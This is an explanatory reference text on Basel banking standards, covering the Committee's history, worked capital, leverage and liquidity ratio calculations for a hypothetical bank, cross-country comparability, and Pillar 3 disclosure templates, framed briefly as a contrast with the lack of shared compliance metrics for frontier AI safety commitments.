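# Quantifiable compliance metrics in banking regulation and their absence in AI safety

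## What a compliance metric is and how the Basel standards work

A compliance metric is a number used to judge whether a firm or a country meets a standard. The best-known example in banking is the capital ratio, which is a bank's loss-absorbing funds divided by its risk-weighted assets. The loss-absorbing funds are mainly shareholders' money, and they take the loss before depositors do when borrowers default. Risk-weighted assets are a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Banks in much of the world calculate the ratio using definitions written by the Basel Committee, an international body, so an analyst can compare a Japanese bank with a French one, though the comparison won't be completely fair.

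Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many have published safety commitments, in which they promise to test their models for severe risks and respond to what they find. No shared number shows whether a developer has kept these commitments. Banking invites comparison because the Basel standards have no legal force of their own, yet outsiders can tell, at least roughly, which banks and countries meet them.

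### A committee without legal powers

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is made up of 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions and is based at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. According to the Committee's own history, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, created it at the end of 1974 after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt. *Basel III A* (McNamara, Piontek and Metrick, 2014) explains why the collapse did damage abroad even though Herstatt was small by world standards. German regulators shut the bank at 4 p.m., which was 10 a.m. in New York. Herstatt had already received foreign currency that day but had not yet paid out the dollars it owed in return. The banks on the other side of those trades lost about $600 million.

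Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus, promise to put each standard into domestic law by an agreed date, and submit to reviews of how well they have done it. Once the Committee agrees on a standard, each country's legislature or regulator writes its own version, and only that version binds the country's banks. The standards are minimums, so any country may require more.

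A country that requires less of its banks than the Basel standards do breaks no law. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*, call deviation "formally costless", and they think governments prefer this arrangement. Rules without legal force are quicker to write than treaties and easier to fit into different legal systems. They also give the large financial powers some of the benefit of coordination while leaving them room to bend the rules for their own banks. On their account, countries are discouraged from deviating mostly by concern for their political credibility.

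The United States shows how late a country can be in adopting the Basel standards. The last parts of the current rulebook were due to take effect on 1 January 2023. American regulators proposed rules that year, but rescinded the proposal in March 2026 and issued new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the month. That vote would come almost four years after the deadline, and the Basel Committee has no power to penalize the delay.

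### Why a fixed number replaced judgement

For most of the twentieth century, many supervisors distrusted fixed ratios because banks differ in ways a single formula misses. As late as 1972, an official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, dismissed capital ratios because "such arbitrary formulas do not always take into account important factors" (quoted in McNamara et al.). Amrein (2024), in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, found the same doubt among the experts who drafted Switzerland's banking law in the 1930s. They thought capital should depend on the risk in a bank's assets but saw little hope of measuring it: "it is not like reading the temperature on a thermometer". The Swiss set minimum ratios anyway, with a lower burden for mortgages. The Bank of England resisted fixed ratios longest. It judged each bank individually, in private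 meetings, and in a 1980 paper it opposed fixed minimums, partly because they might encourage banks to do too much business on the capital they had.

By the 1980s governments wanted a comparison between countries, which private judgement could not produce. Bank capital had been shrinking relative to assets for years. In the United States, equity fell from about 8% of bank assets in 1960 to below 6% by 1975. The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 then put the solvency of large international banks in doubt. In 1983 the US Congress demanded a review of capital requirements. It also asked for other countries to converge on similar rules, because it feared that American banks would lose business to foreign rivals. Japanese banks were the obvious worry, since they traditionally operated with much less capital.

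Differing definitions of "capital" hindered the Committee when it began to compare large banks in 1984. Swiss rules counted hidden reserves, and the British treated subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other creditors, as comparable to shareholders' equity. That year Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested a simple 5% ratio of capital to assets, but the other governors rejected it. In January 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom bypassed the Committee and announced a bilateral agreement on a common definition of capital and on risk weights. Japan joined later that year. Amrein describes the rest of the Committee as facing a fait accompli, and the Committee agreed on a common framework that December.

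The resulting Accord of July 1988 required capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. The 8% was a compromise after earlier suggestions of 10% and 9%, and most banks already had between 7% and 10%. The definition of capital was also a compromise. At least half had to be equity and disclosed reserves, but the rest could include hidden reserves and subordinated debt. Without the subordinated debt, British and American banks would have had trouble meeting the minimum. So the 8% was not based on a careful estimate of how much capital a bank needs to survive. But the negotiators did agree on a single definition, though a flawed one, that every member would use. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the internationally active banks of the Group of Ten met the minimum.

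### From Basel I to Basel III

The 1988 Accord, or Basel I, covered credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. It sorted assets into five classes with risk weights from 0% for cash to 100% for corporate debt. Basel II, which the Committee released in 2004, has three pillars. Pillar 1 is the minimum capital requirement. Pillar 2 is review by supervisors, who can demand more capital from a particular bank. Pillar 3 is disclosure, so that investors can see a bank's risks and respond to them. Basel II also gave a much larger role to internal models, banks' own statistical models for setting risk weights, which the Committee had first allowed in 1996 for losses on traded assets. Basel III, agreed in 2010 after the financial crisis and completed in 2017, kept the three pillars and required more capital of better quality. It added a leverage ratio that does not use risk weights, liquidity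 ratios to reduce the risk of a bank running out of cash, and an output floor that limits how far an internal model can lower a bank's capital requirement.

McNamara and colleagues read the three pillars as a synthesis of the two older traditions, with the fixed number in Pillar 1 and room for judgement in the other two. Basel II ran to 347 pages, compared with 30 for Basel I. The extra detail did not secure lasting trust, and the Committee itself concedes that many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the peak of the 2007–09 crisis.

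### Four uses of a number

Whether a metric is good depends on what it is used for. A minimum requirement is a level that a firm must keep to, like the 8%. A trigger is a level above which further duties begin, and exceeding it does not show whether the firm is safe. *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026) covers a possible change to one banking trigger, the size at which a bank must file additional data on its importance to the financial system. A threshold of €350 billion would release 24 banks, about 60% of those that now file. A metric can also be used without a threshold, either as a disclosure item, which a firm must publish for readers to interpret, or as a basis for ranking firms or countries.

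A number that works well for one of these purposes can fail for another. Size is a decent trigger for closer supervision because it is easy to measure and big banks need more scrutiny, but a maximum size would be a strange definition of a safe bank. In Britain, the Bank of England used capital ratios in supervision for years but refused to disclose them publicly, arguing that a bank in trouble would find it harder to raise new capital once its ratio was public. The banks' trade association added that disclosure might push banks to hold more capital than they needed.

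Ranking banks by capital ratio requires more accurate figures than checking whether they meet a minimum. Suppose one bank reports a ratio of 13% and another 12%. Both would clear an 8% minimum even if either figure were modestly wrong. But a reader who concludes that the first bank is safer is relying on the one-point gap, and if each bank set its risk weights with its own model, that gap may come from the models. The Committee's studies found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets.

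### Five tests for a compliance metric

The five tests below are this reference's own criteria; no regulator has issued them. A metric can pass each one more or less well.

1. *It has one definition everywhere.* A limit of 50 km/h means the same speed on every street, while "drive with care" means whatever each driver takes it to mean.
2. *An outsider can recompute it from records.* A householder who doubts an electricity bill can subtract the old meter reading from the new one and multiply by the price.
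3. *It tracks the harm.* A driver's blood alcohol level rises with the chance of a crash; the driver's bar bill is a poorer guide, since friends may have drunk most of it.
4. *It is hard to improve without reducing the risk.* A driver who brakes for a speed camera and accelerates past it keeps a clean record and makes the road hardly any safer.
5. *A stated consequence follows at a stated level.* A driver can look up in advance the fine for doing 70 in a 50 zone.

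The second and third tests conflict. Anyone with a bank's books could repeat the Basel I calculation, because it had only five weights. Critics objected that the classes were arbitrary and reflected little of the actual risk of the loans in them. Internal models were supposed to fix that, but they made the ratio much harder for an outsider to reproduce.

Banks can shrink their balance sheets around the reporting date to improve the figures they report, a practice called window dressing. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) finalised measures against it in its framework for global systemically important banks, the ones whose failure would do the most damage worldwide.

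The result of the fifth test differs for banks and countries. Basel III adds a layer of equity, called the capital conservation buffer, above the minimum, and a bank that draws on this buffer faces limits on payouts such as dividends. There is no schedule of penalties for a country that adopts the rule late or not at all, but it faces criticism from its peers and a poor mark on a public dashboard.

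### Formal and substantive compliance

A country complies formally with a standard when it adopts the standard on paper, and substantively when its banks and supervisors behave as the standard intends. A government can enact the 8% minimum while its supervisors let banks value bad loans as if they were good ones, which keeps the reported capital ratio high. Formal compliance that hides a substantive failure in this way is called mock compliance. Banks can also meet a standard before their country adopts it. When Britain moved to the Basel framework in 1989, the Bank of England noted that British banks already met the 8% minimum.

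Adoption is much the easier of the two to count, but the figure depends on what is counted. At the end of September 2025, by the Basel Committee's tally, the output floor was in force in around 80% of member jurisdictions and the revised rules on market risk in nearly 40%. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, put the share for the full set of revised standards at only about a third. Less than six months later, the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) gave a figure of about 75%, which included countries due to implement the standards "shortly". These figures are compatible because they count different things, but any one of them alone would give a partial picture of how well the system works. They all measure the adoption of rules, not how faithfully banks apply them.

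Substantive compliance also has a limit, which appears in the debate over what went wrong before 2008. Delimatsis and colleagues report that many commentators consider the standards sound enough and blame countries for adopting and enforcing them unevenly. The economist Dani Rodrik, whom they quote, blames the standards, because Basel II relied on credit rating agencies and banks' own models to set the risk weights. If Rodrik is right, a country could have done everything Basel II intended and still have had a banking crisis, because the ratio tracked the harm poorly.

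## How capital and liquidity ratios are calculated

The risk weights that Rodrik blames are part of the capital ratio's denominator. The numerator, capital, has a long definition of its own. A hypothetical bank with €100bn of assets illustrates both. It holds €30bn in government bonds, €40bn in mortgages and €30bn in loans to companies. Its shareholders supply €4.2bn of its funding, and it has borrowed the other €95.8bn from depositors and investors.

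### What counts as capital

Capital is a source of funding, not cash in a vault, and the bank has lent it out along with the deposits. It differs from a deposit because the bank never has to repay it, or has to repay it only after its other debts. If the invented bank loses €1bn on bad loans, its shareholders' €4.2bn shrinks to €3.2bn, and it still owes its depositors the full amount.

Basel III sorts capital into layers by how dependably each absorbs losses. Common equity tier 1 (CET1) is the most dependable. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), it includes common shares, the premium investors paid for them, retained earnings and other disclosed reserves. Hidden reserves, which the 1988 Accord allowed, no longer count. Banks then subtract assets that would probably be worth little if the bank failed, such as goodwill from past takeovers. Under the BIS text, most of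 these deductions come out of CET1.

Additional tier 1 consists of instruments with no repayment date, such as preferred shares and bonds that convert into shares when the bank is in trouble. Additional tier 1 and CET1 together form tier 1, which should absorb losses while the bank is still operating. Tier 2 is mainly subordinated debt with a maturity of at least five years, and it absorbs losses once the bank has failed. According to the BIS's *Definition of capital in Basel III*, every instrument must be able to absorb losses in full when the bank stops being viable, before taxpayers lose anything. All of the invented bank's €4.2bn is CET1.

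### From assets to risk-weighted assets

The bank multiplies each exposure by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, or RWA. In billions of euros:

$$\text{RWA} = (0\% \times 30) + (30\% \times 40) + (100\% \times 30) = 0 + 12 + 30 = 42$$

The three percentages are current standard weights from the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, but each applies only under certain conditions. Government bonds get 0% if the issuer has a credit rating between AAA and AA–. Bonds from a country rated A get 20%, and if the invented bank held those bonds, its RWA would be 48. A large exception is that regulators may let banks apply a lower weight to their own government's debt in the domestic currency, so a zero weight doesn't always mean that a rating agency thinks the bonds are safe.

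The 30% mortgage weight applies to loans worth between 60% and 80% of the property's value. The weight falls to 20% for loans up to half the property's value and rises to 70% for loans worth more than the property. Loans that depend on rental income have higher weights. Someone independent of the lending decision has to value the property. Basel lets countries choose between two methods of weighting these loans. For a €70,000 loan on a €100,000 home, the simpler method applies 30% to the whole loan, which gives RWA of €21,000. The alternative applies 20% to the first €55,000 and the borrower's own weight, usually 75%, to the remaining €15,000, which gives €22,250.

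Loans to companies without a credit rating get a 100% risk weight, unless the company is small. Where regulators allow the use of ratings, the weight ranges from 20% for the best companies to 150% for the worst. A real bank would also add RWA for trading losses and for operational losses such as fraud, both of which this example omits.

### The division, the minimums and the buffers

The invented bank's CET1 ratio is its €4.2bn of CET1 divided by its €42bn of RWA, or 10%. Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank must at all times have CET1 of at least 4.5% of RWA, tier 1 of at least 6% and total capital of at least 8%. For this bank, the minimums are €1.89bn, €2.52bn and €3.36bn, and it meets all three.

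The bank falls slightly short of the capital conservation buffer, which requires a further 2.5% of RWA in CET1. Because it has no additional tier 1 or tier 2, it must use CET1 to meet the entire 8% requirement, which leaves only 2% for the buffer. A bank in the top quarter of the buffer must retain 40% of its earnings, so this one can pay out at most 60% in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The share it must retain would rise to 60%, 80% and then 100% as the buffer shrank. If the bank replaced €0.84bn of its ordinary borrowing with tier 2 bonds, those bonds would cover the last two percentage points of the 8% and the restriction would no longer apply. The CET1 ratio would still be 10%, so a reader can't tell from that ratio alone whether the bank's payouts are restricted.

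Falling below a minimum requirement is far more serious than using the buffer. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the authorities then treat the bank as no longer viable and put it through resolution, the procedure for restructuring or winding down a failed bank. The Basel Committee wants banks to use the buffer in bad times and says it should not become a new minimum. But bank managers dislike the payout limits and try to keep enough capital to stay well clear of them.

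Two more buffers can apply, and both must also consist of CET1. The countercyclical buffer normally ranges from 0% to 2.5%. National authorities raise it when credit is growing too fast and release it in a downturn. The other buffer is a surcharge of 1% to 3.5% for global systemically important banks. Any extra requirement under Pillar 2 is added to these.

### Internal models and the output floor

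With its supervisor's approval, a bank can replace many of the standard weights with estimates from internal models. Suppose the invented bank's models give weights of 15% for its mortgages and 50% for its company loans. Mortgages now contribute 6 to RWA and company loans 15, so RWA falls from 42 to 21 and the CET1 ratio doubles to 20%, even though the bank's assets and capital have not changed.

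The models may be right, since a bank with careful lending standards does face lower losses than a fixed weight implies. But banks have an obvious interest in low weights, so the output floor limits the benefit:

$$\text{RWA} = \max(\text{modelled RWA},\ 72.5\% \times \text{standard RWA})$$

For the invented bank, 72.5% of 42 is 30.45. That is more than 21, so the bank must use 30.45, which gives a ratio of 13.8%. For any bank, modelling can raise the capital ratio to at most 1/0.725, or about 1.38, times the ratio under the standard weights.

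The floor applies to total RWA, not to each class of assets. In the Basel Committee's example, a bank has modelled RWA of 76 and standard RWA of 140, so the floor raises its RWA to 101.5. The bank's models cut the RWA for one class of assets from 32 to 5, far more than 27.5%, and no rule reverses that estimate. A bank can therefore assign very low modelled weights to some loans if its other weights are high enough.

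The Committee also phased in the floor, starting at 50% in 2023, reaching 65% in 2026 and ending at 72.5% in 2028. During the phase-in, supervisors may cap the resulting increase in a bank's RWA at 25% of its RWA before the floor. With that cap, the invented bank would use RWA of 26.25 in 2026 and report a ratio of 16%.

### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio does without risk weights altogether:

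$$\text{Leverage ratio} = \frac{\text{tier 1 capital}}{\text{total exposure}} \geq 3\%$$

The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* describes the ratio as a "backstop" to the risk-based rules. Total exposure includes everything on the balance sheet, plus set amounts for derivatives, loans of securities and off-balance-sheet commitments such as undrawn credit lines. With few exceptions, a bank may not reduce this total to account for collateral or guarantees. The largest global banks must add half of their risk-based surcharge to the 3% minimum.

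The invented bank has no off-balance-sheet business, so its leverage ratio is 4.2 divided by 100, or 4.2%, whatever its models show.

| | Standard weights | Internal models, no floor | Internal models, 72.5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWA (€bn) | 42 | 21 | 30.45 |
| CET1 ratio | 10% | 20% | 13.8% |
| Capital needed for the 8% minimum and 2.5% buffer (€bn) | 4.41 | 2.21 | 3.20 |
| Leverage ratio | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
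| Tier 1 needed for a 3% leverage ratio (€bn) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Without the floor, the risk-based rules would let the bank hold about €2.2bn of capital against €100bn of assets, but the leverage ratio would still require €3bn. With the floor, the risk-based requirement is again slightly stricter than the leverage ratio.

A leverage ratio on its own would have the opposite fault, because it ignores how risky each asset is. If the bank sold all its government bonds and lent the money to unrated companies, it would become much riskier, and its CET1 ratio under the standard weights would drop from 10% to 5.8%, but its leverage ratio would stay at 4.2%.

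### The two liquidity ratios

Even a bank with plenty of capital can run out of cash if its depositors all want their money in the same week. The liquidity coverage ratio, or LCR, covers the next month:

$$\text{LCR} = \frac{\text{high-quality liquid assets}}{\text{net cash outflows over 30 days of stress}} \geq 100\%$$

SAMA's *Basel III*, the version in the Saudi central bank's rulebook, describes high-quality liquid assets as unpledged assets that a bank can turn into cash "easily and immediately in private markets". Government bonds are the usual example. The Basel Committee's *Cash inflows and outflows* defines the denominator as expected outflows minus expected inflows in a specified stress scenario. The standard sets the share of each kind of funding that a bank must assume it will lose, for instance 5% of stable insured household deposits and all borrowing from other financial firms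 that falls due within the 30 days.

The invented bank has €60bn of stable household deposits, €20bn of one-month borrowing from financial firms and €15.8bn of its own bonds that mature in several years. It would lose €3bn of the deposits and all of the one-month borrowing. If it expects €3bn in loan repayments, its net outflow is €20bn. It holds €30bn of government bonds, so its LCR is 150%. The 100% minimum applies only in normal times. The BIS text expressly allows a bank to use up its liquid assets and fall below the minimum in a crisis, because a reserve it could not use would not help it.

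The net stable funding ratio, or NSFR, looks a year ahead:

$$\text{NSFR} = \frac{\text{available stable funding}}{\text{required stable funding}} \geq 100\%$$

The net stable funding ratio (NSFR) applies weights to both sides of the balance sheet. Funding that is likely to stay counts for more, so capital and long-term bonds count in full, stable household deposits at 95%, and borrowing from financial firms for less than six months at zero. The invented bank has 4.2 + 57 + 15.8, or €77bn, of stable funding. Assets that are harder to sell require more stable funding. The requirement is 5% for the government bonds, 65% for long-term mortgages with low risk weights and 85% for long-term company loans. The bank therefore needs €53bn, and its NSFR is 77/53, or 145%.

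The NSFR can reveal a funding risk before the LCR does. If households withdraw half of their deposits and the bank replaces the €30bn with 60-day loans from other financial firms, it will have to refinance that amount within two months. The LCR rises to 162% because none of the loans fall due within 30 days. But the NSFR drops to 92%, below the minimum, because the loans don't count as stable funding.

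Real banks usually have more capital than the invented one. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) found a median CET1 ratio of 12.7% and a median leverage ratio of 5.5% across a sample of banks between 2011 and 2021. The median LCR was about 140% and the median NSFR was 115%.

### What the ratios rest on

The ratios are simple arithmetic on figures from the bank's accounts, so they are only as reliable as the accounts. Much of that reliability comes from double-entry bookkeeping, in which every asset has a matching source of funding, so a bank that writes down an asset must take the loss out of its equity. If the invented bank admits that €1bn of its company loans will never be repaid, then, ignoring tax, its loans fall to €29bn, its CET1 to €3.2bn and its RWA to €41bn. The ratio drops from 10% to 7.8%, and the bank breaches the 8% total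 capital minimum because it has no other capital to count. If it doesn't write down the loans, it still reports 10%. A write-down of 1% of its assets is enough to make the bank fail, so the result depends a good deal on who checks the valuation.

External auditors first check whether a bank's accounts follow the accounting standard, including the provisions for bad loans, and sign an opinion. That opinion can also affect other banks' ratios. Under the standardised approach, a lender without a usable credit rating for another bank must sort it into one of three grades. The best grade normally has a risk weight of 40% and the worst 150%, and a higher weight means the lender must hold more capital against its loans to that bank. According to the Basel Committee, an adverse audit opinion, or an auditor's serious doubt that the bank can continue in business, puts it in the worst grade for a year.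 A bank that does not publish whether it meets its minimum requirements can't get the best grade.

Legal definitions determine what banks and auditors may call capital. A share that counts as CET1 must be "clearly and separately disclosed on the bank's balance sheet", a criterion that the BIS's *Basel III definition of capital* quotes in its answers to banks' questions. Some countries adopt the Basel Committee's wording almost unchanged. SIF, the Swiss government's secretariat for international finance, publishes the chapter on capital with the Committee's paragraph numbers, and the Saudi rulebook uses the Committee's text on liquidity. Analysts in different countries can therefore start from the same sentence when they disagree about an instrument.

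Finally, supervisors have access to information that the public does not, so outsiders have to trust that someone has checked it. Supervisors can send inspectors into a bank to read individual loan files. A bank needs explicit approval before it uses internal models for credit risk, and it must be able to show its supervisor that it has assessed its borrowers properly.

The Basel Committee could define its 1988 capital ratio mostly in terms of numbers that already existed, because companies had long kept double-entry accounts and had them audited for owners, lenders and tax collectors. A similar ratio for AI would first need comparable numbers.

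### How far the ratios are comparable

Baudino and colleagues at the BIS and its Financial Stability Institute made the most thorough recent comparison of large banks. It covers the 29 global systemically important banks, which hold around 70% of the world's bank assets. The researchers had to collect the figures by hand from public annual reports, which used different layouts.

The minimum for total capital is 8% in all seven jurisdictions, but the requirements added on top of it differ. The table gives average binding requirements at the end of 2025. RWA density is RWA as a share of total assets. The last column is the product of that density and the total requirement, which is roughly the capital banks must hold per €100 of assets.

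| Home of the banks | CET1 required (% of RWA) | Total capital required (% of RWA) | RWA density (% of assets) | Capital required per €100 of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 11.3 | 16.2 | 26.2 | €4.3 |
| Switzerland | 10.6 | 15.0 | 30.5 | €4.6 |
| European banking union | 10.3 | 14.7 | 28.0 | €4.1 |
| United States (standard approach) | 10.5 | 14.0 | 44.9 | €6.3 |
| China | 9.0 | 12.0 | 54.9 | €6.6 |
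| Japan | 8.3 | 11.9 | 27.9 | €3.3 |
| Canada | 8.0 | 11.6 | 30.9 | €3.6 |

Measured against risk-weighted assets, Britain's capital requirements are the strictest and China's are among the mildest. Measured against total assets, China's are the strictest and Britain's are in the middle. Neither ranking is conclusive, because a higher ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets can mean riskier assets, more cautious measurement, or both. The data suggest that regulators who allow low risk weights tend to require higher capital ratios in return.

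What counts as "required" also differs by country. At the end of 2025, Canada expected its largest banks to hold another 3.5% of RWA, which would raise its total to 15.1%, but a bank that falls short faces no automatic limit on payouts. Canada cut this buffer to 3% in June 2026. Japan sets no explicit figure above its buffers, and its supervisors convey their expectations privately. Banks' actual capital ratios differ less than their requirements, perhaps because the banks benchmark themselves against one another.

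Baudino and colleagues could partly test how much of the gap in density between American and other large banks comes from method, because many banks now publish their RWA under the standard weights as well as under their own models. American rules already hold most large US banks to standard weights for credit risk. When the researchers applied that constraint to the large banks of the banking union, Canada, Switzerland and Japan, their median density rose from 28% to 36%. The American median is 45%, so the change of method closes roughly half the gap. The researchers attribute the rest to American banks holding fewer home loans and lending more to companies and other institutions. With standard weights for everything, the median in the four jurisdictions was 44%. The full output floor of 72.5% would bind for all but one of these banks.

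Countries are phasing in that floor on different timetables, which makes today's ratios harder to compare. If every supervisor had approved the same models, the invented bank would have reported a CET1 ratio of 20% at the end of 2025 in both the banking union, where the 50% floor was too low to affect it, and Britain, which had not started phasing in the floor. It would have reported 18.2% in Japan, where the floor was 55%, 16.7% in Switzerland, 14.8% in Canada and 13.8% in China, which adopted the full 72.5% at once. In practice, China restricts internal models more than most countries do. These gaps should narrow by 2030, though Canada has paused its increases and the American proposals of March 2026 would end the use of internal models for credit risk instead of setting an output floor.

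The leverage ratio also depends on how accountants measure a balance sheet. American accounting rules let a bank offset what it owes on derivatives against what the same counterparties owe it, even if it doesn't intend to settle the net amount. The international standards used in Europe and elsewhere are stricter. If the invented bank added €10bn of derivative assets and €10bn of matching liabilities, its total assets could stay at €100bn under the American rules and rise to €110bn under the international ones. Its capital would then be 4.2% of total assets under the American rules and 3.8% under the international ones.

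The Basel measure of exposure has its own formula for derivatives, partly to remove this difference, and the Basel Committee tested whether it works. The Committee used data from 2014 to 2019 and controlled for features such as a bank's size and the share of loans in its assets. Compared with the international standards, American accounting raised the plain ratio of tier 1 capital to total assets by 1.6 percentage points. For the Basel leverage ratio, the difference was less than 0.8 points. For banks under other national standards, the gap shrank only from about 1.6 to 1.3 points, which is still large relative to the 3% minimum.

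The estimates are rough because nearly all the banks in a country use the same accounting standard, so the Committee could not separate the standard's effect from other differences between countries. From late 2017, when the final Basel definition came into use, the estimated American gap was under 0.3 points, but there were too few observations to be confident in that figure.

Regulators have also deliberately changed how the leverage ratio is calculated. During the pandemic, several let banks exclude their deposits at the central bank from total exposure, which raised the average ratio by 0.8 to 1.1 points in Japan and the Netherlands and by 0.3 to 0.5 points in France and Britain. Britain and Japan still allow this. The Basel Committee permits the exemption only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, and a country that uses it must raise its minimum ratio to compensate. The minimum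 is 3.25% in Britain and 3.15% in Japan. Banks must also publish the ratio without the exemption, so someone comparing a Japanese bank with a Canadian one can at least undo this adjustment.

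## How Pillar 3 templates make bank disclosures comparable

Pillar 3, the part of the Basel framework that prescribes what banks must disclose, requires them to publish the leverage ratio both with and without the central-bank exemption. The Basel Committee's *Disclosure requirements* (2026) contains the current rules, in 211 pages of blank forms and instructions. The Committee's aim is market discipline. Investors who can see that a bank is running down its capital can demand a higher return or take their money elsewhere, which gives its managers a reason to be cautious besides pressure from the supervisor.

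### Fixed and flexible formats

Of the 82 Pillar 3 disclosure forms, 15 require only descriptions, such as a bank's policy on pay, and the other 67 require figures or both figures and descriptions, according to the Basel Committee's *Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure* (2025). In a fixed template, the Committee prescribes and numbers the rows and columns. A bank may delete a row that doesn't apply to it or add sub-rows with more detail, but it may not renumber the rest, so row 5 of the key-metrics template is always the CET1 ratio. In a flexible template, a bank may choose its own layout if the information is comparable to what the template requires and about as detailed.

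A bank may also leave out figures that it considers too small to matter. It must then explain why, describe the portfolios it excluded and give their total RWA.

Banks publish the headline ratios every quarter, some breakdowns every six months and a description of how they manage risk once a year. They must publish each Pillar 3 report at the same time as the financial report for the same period. If a bank publishes only annual accounts and does so five weeks after the year ends, it also has five weeks after each quarter ends to publish its quarterly Pillar 3 figures. Banks outside the Committee's member countries use similar schedules. For example, Opportunity Bank in Uganda lists its key metrics as a quarterly disclosure due on the 30th of the following month.

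The schedule of fixed and flexible formats, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Format and reporting frequency of each disclosure requirement* (2015), dates from January 2015. Pilková, Munk and colleagues (2021), in *Pillar 3*, review studies that found Pillar 3 reports general, repetitive, backward-looking and too unstandardised to compare. In one of these studies, Kabir and Sobhani examined 46 banks between 2009 and 2013 and judged their risk disclosures to be poor. They also found that banks copied their competitors' format without explaining their own significant risks, so a common layout doesn't guarantee that a report is informative.

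### The key-metrics template, row by row

Template KM1 puts a bank's main ratios on one form. Each bank enters figures for the latest quarter-end and the four before it, so a reader can follow a year's changes. The table below shows the latest column for the hypothetical bank from the previous section, which has €100bn of assets and uses internal models with the full 72.5% output floor. The bank is assumed to face no countercyclical buffer or surcharge and to have the same liquidity every day.

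| Row | Item | Hypothetical bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | CET1, tier 1 and total capital | €4.2bn each |
| 4 | Total RWA | €30.45bn |
| 4a | Total RWA before the output floor | €21bn |
| 5–7 | CET1, tier 1 and total capital ratios | 13.8% each |
| 5b–7b | The same three ratios before the output floor | 20% each |
| 8–10 | Conservation buffer, countercyclical buffer, surcharge | 2.5%, 0%, 0% |
| 11 | Total buffer requirement | 2.5% |
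| 12 | CET1 left after meeting the minimum requirements | 5.8% |
| 13 | Leverage ratio exposure | €100bn |
| 14 | Leverage ratio | 4.2% |
| 15–16 | High-quality liquid assets, net cash outflow | €30bn, €20bn |
| 17 | Liquidity coverage ratio | 150% |
| 18–19 | Available and required stable funding | €77bn, €53bn |
| 20 | Net stable funding ratio | 145% |

Rows 11 and 12 show whether the bank's buffer is intact, which a reader can't tell from the CET1 ratio alone. Row 12 is 5.8% because this bank must meet the whole 8% requirement with CET1. That is more than the 2.5% buffer in row 11, so the bank can pay dividends freely. Under the standard weights, row 12 would be 2%, and the bank would face limits on payouts.

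Some rows have lettered versions that show a bank's figures without temporary regulatory relief. In rows 1a, 2a and 3a, banks report their capital as if they had already absorbed the full effect of accounting for expected loan losses, an effect that some regulators let them phase in. Row 14b gives the leverage ratio without any temporary exemption for central bank reserves. Readers can use these rows to compare banks on the same terms even if their regulators have treated them differently.

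The rows in KM1 don't all cover the same period. The capital rows describe the last day of the quarter, while rows 15 to 17 are averages of daily figures over the quarter. The leverage exposure in row 13 can be a quarter-end figure or an average, depending on the country.

### What the longer templates add

An outsider could not check much with KM1 alone, so the Committee links KM1's rows to longer templates and lists which cells must agree. For example, total RWA in row 4 must equal the total in OV1, the overview of RWA.

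In OV1, banks break down their RWA by type of risk and by method. A reader can see how much comes from loans, trading and operational losses, and how much of the credit risk the bank measured with its own models. Rows 26 to 28 cover the output floor. In 2026, when the floor is 65%, the hypothetical bank would enter 65% in row 26 and €6.3bn in row 27, the amount that raises its RWA from €21bn to 65% of €42bn. If its supervisor capped the increase at 25%, it would enter €5.25bn in row 28. The reader could see that the cap had reduced the bank's RWA by €1.05bn.

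Two other templates, CC1 and CC2, connect a bank's capital to its published accounts. In CC2, the bank sets out its balance sheet and lists any subsidiaries that the accounts include but the capital rules leave out, or the reverse. It then splits the balance sheet lines until each component of capital is visible, and matches the components to the capital calculation in CC1. An analyst can trace the CET1 in KM1 through CC1 and CC2 to the shareholders' equity in the annual report.

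The leverage template, LR2, has four blocks: balance-sheet assets, derivatives, securities financing (lending cash against securities, or securities against cash) and off-balance-sheet commitments. Banks must also report the leverage ratio using the quarter's daily average of securities financing instead of the quarter-end amount. If the hypothetical bank's securities financing averaged €10bn more over the quarter than on its last day, its average-based exposure would be about €110bn and its leverage ratio 3.8% instead of 4.2%. Such a gap suggests that the bank shrank its balance sheet for the reporting date.

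In the liquidity template, LIQ1, banks enter each type of funding before and after the assumed stress. The hypothetical bank would put €60bn of stable deposits in one column and €3bn in the next, so readers can see the assumed 5% outflow. But they can't always reproduce the published liquidity coverage ratio from the other figures, because banks average the daily ratios. If a bank has €30bn of liquid assets throughout, and its net outflow is €20bn on half the days and €30bn on the other half, its daily ratios are 150% and 100%. It will publish 125%, but a reader who divides average assets by average outflows will get 120%.

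### Modelled and standardised figures side by side

Every bank that uses internal models must publish template CMS1 each quarter. It has four columns:

- RWA that the bank calculates with its approved models
- RWA for portfolios where it already uses the standard method
- the sum of these two, which is its actual RWA before the output floor
- the RWA it would have if it used the standard method for everything

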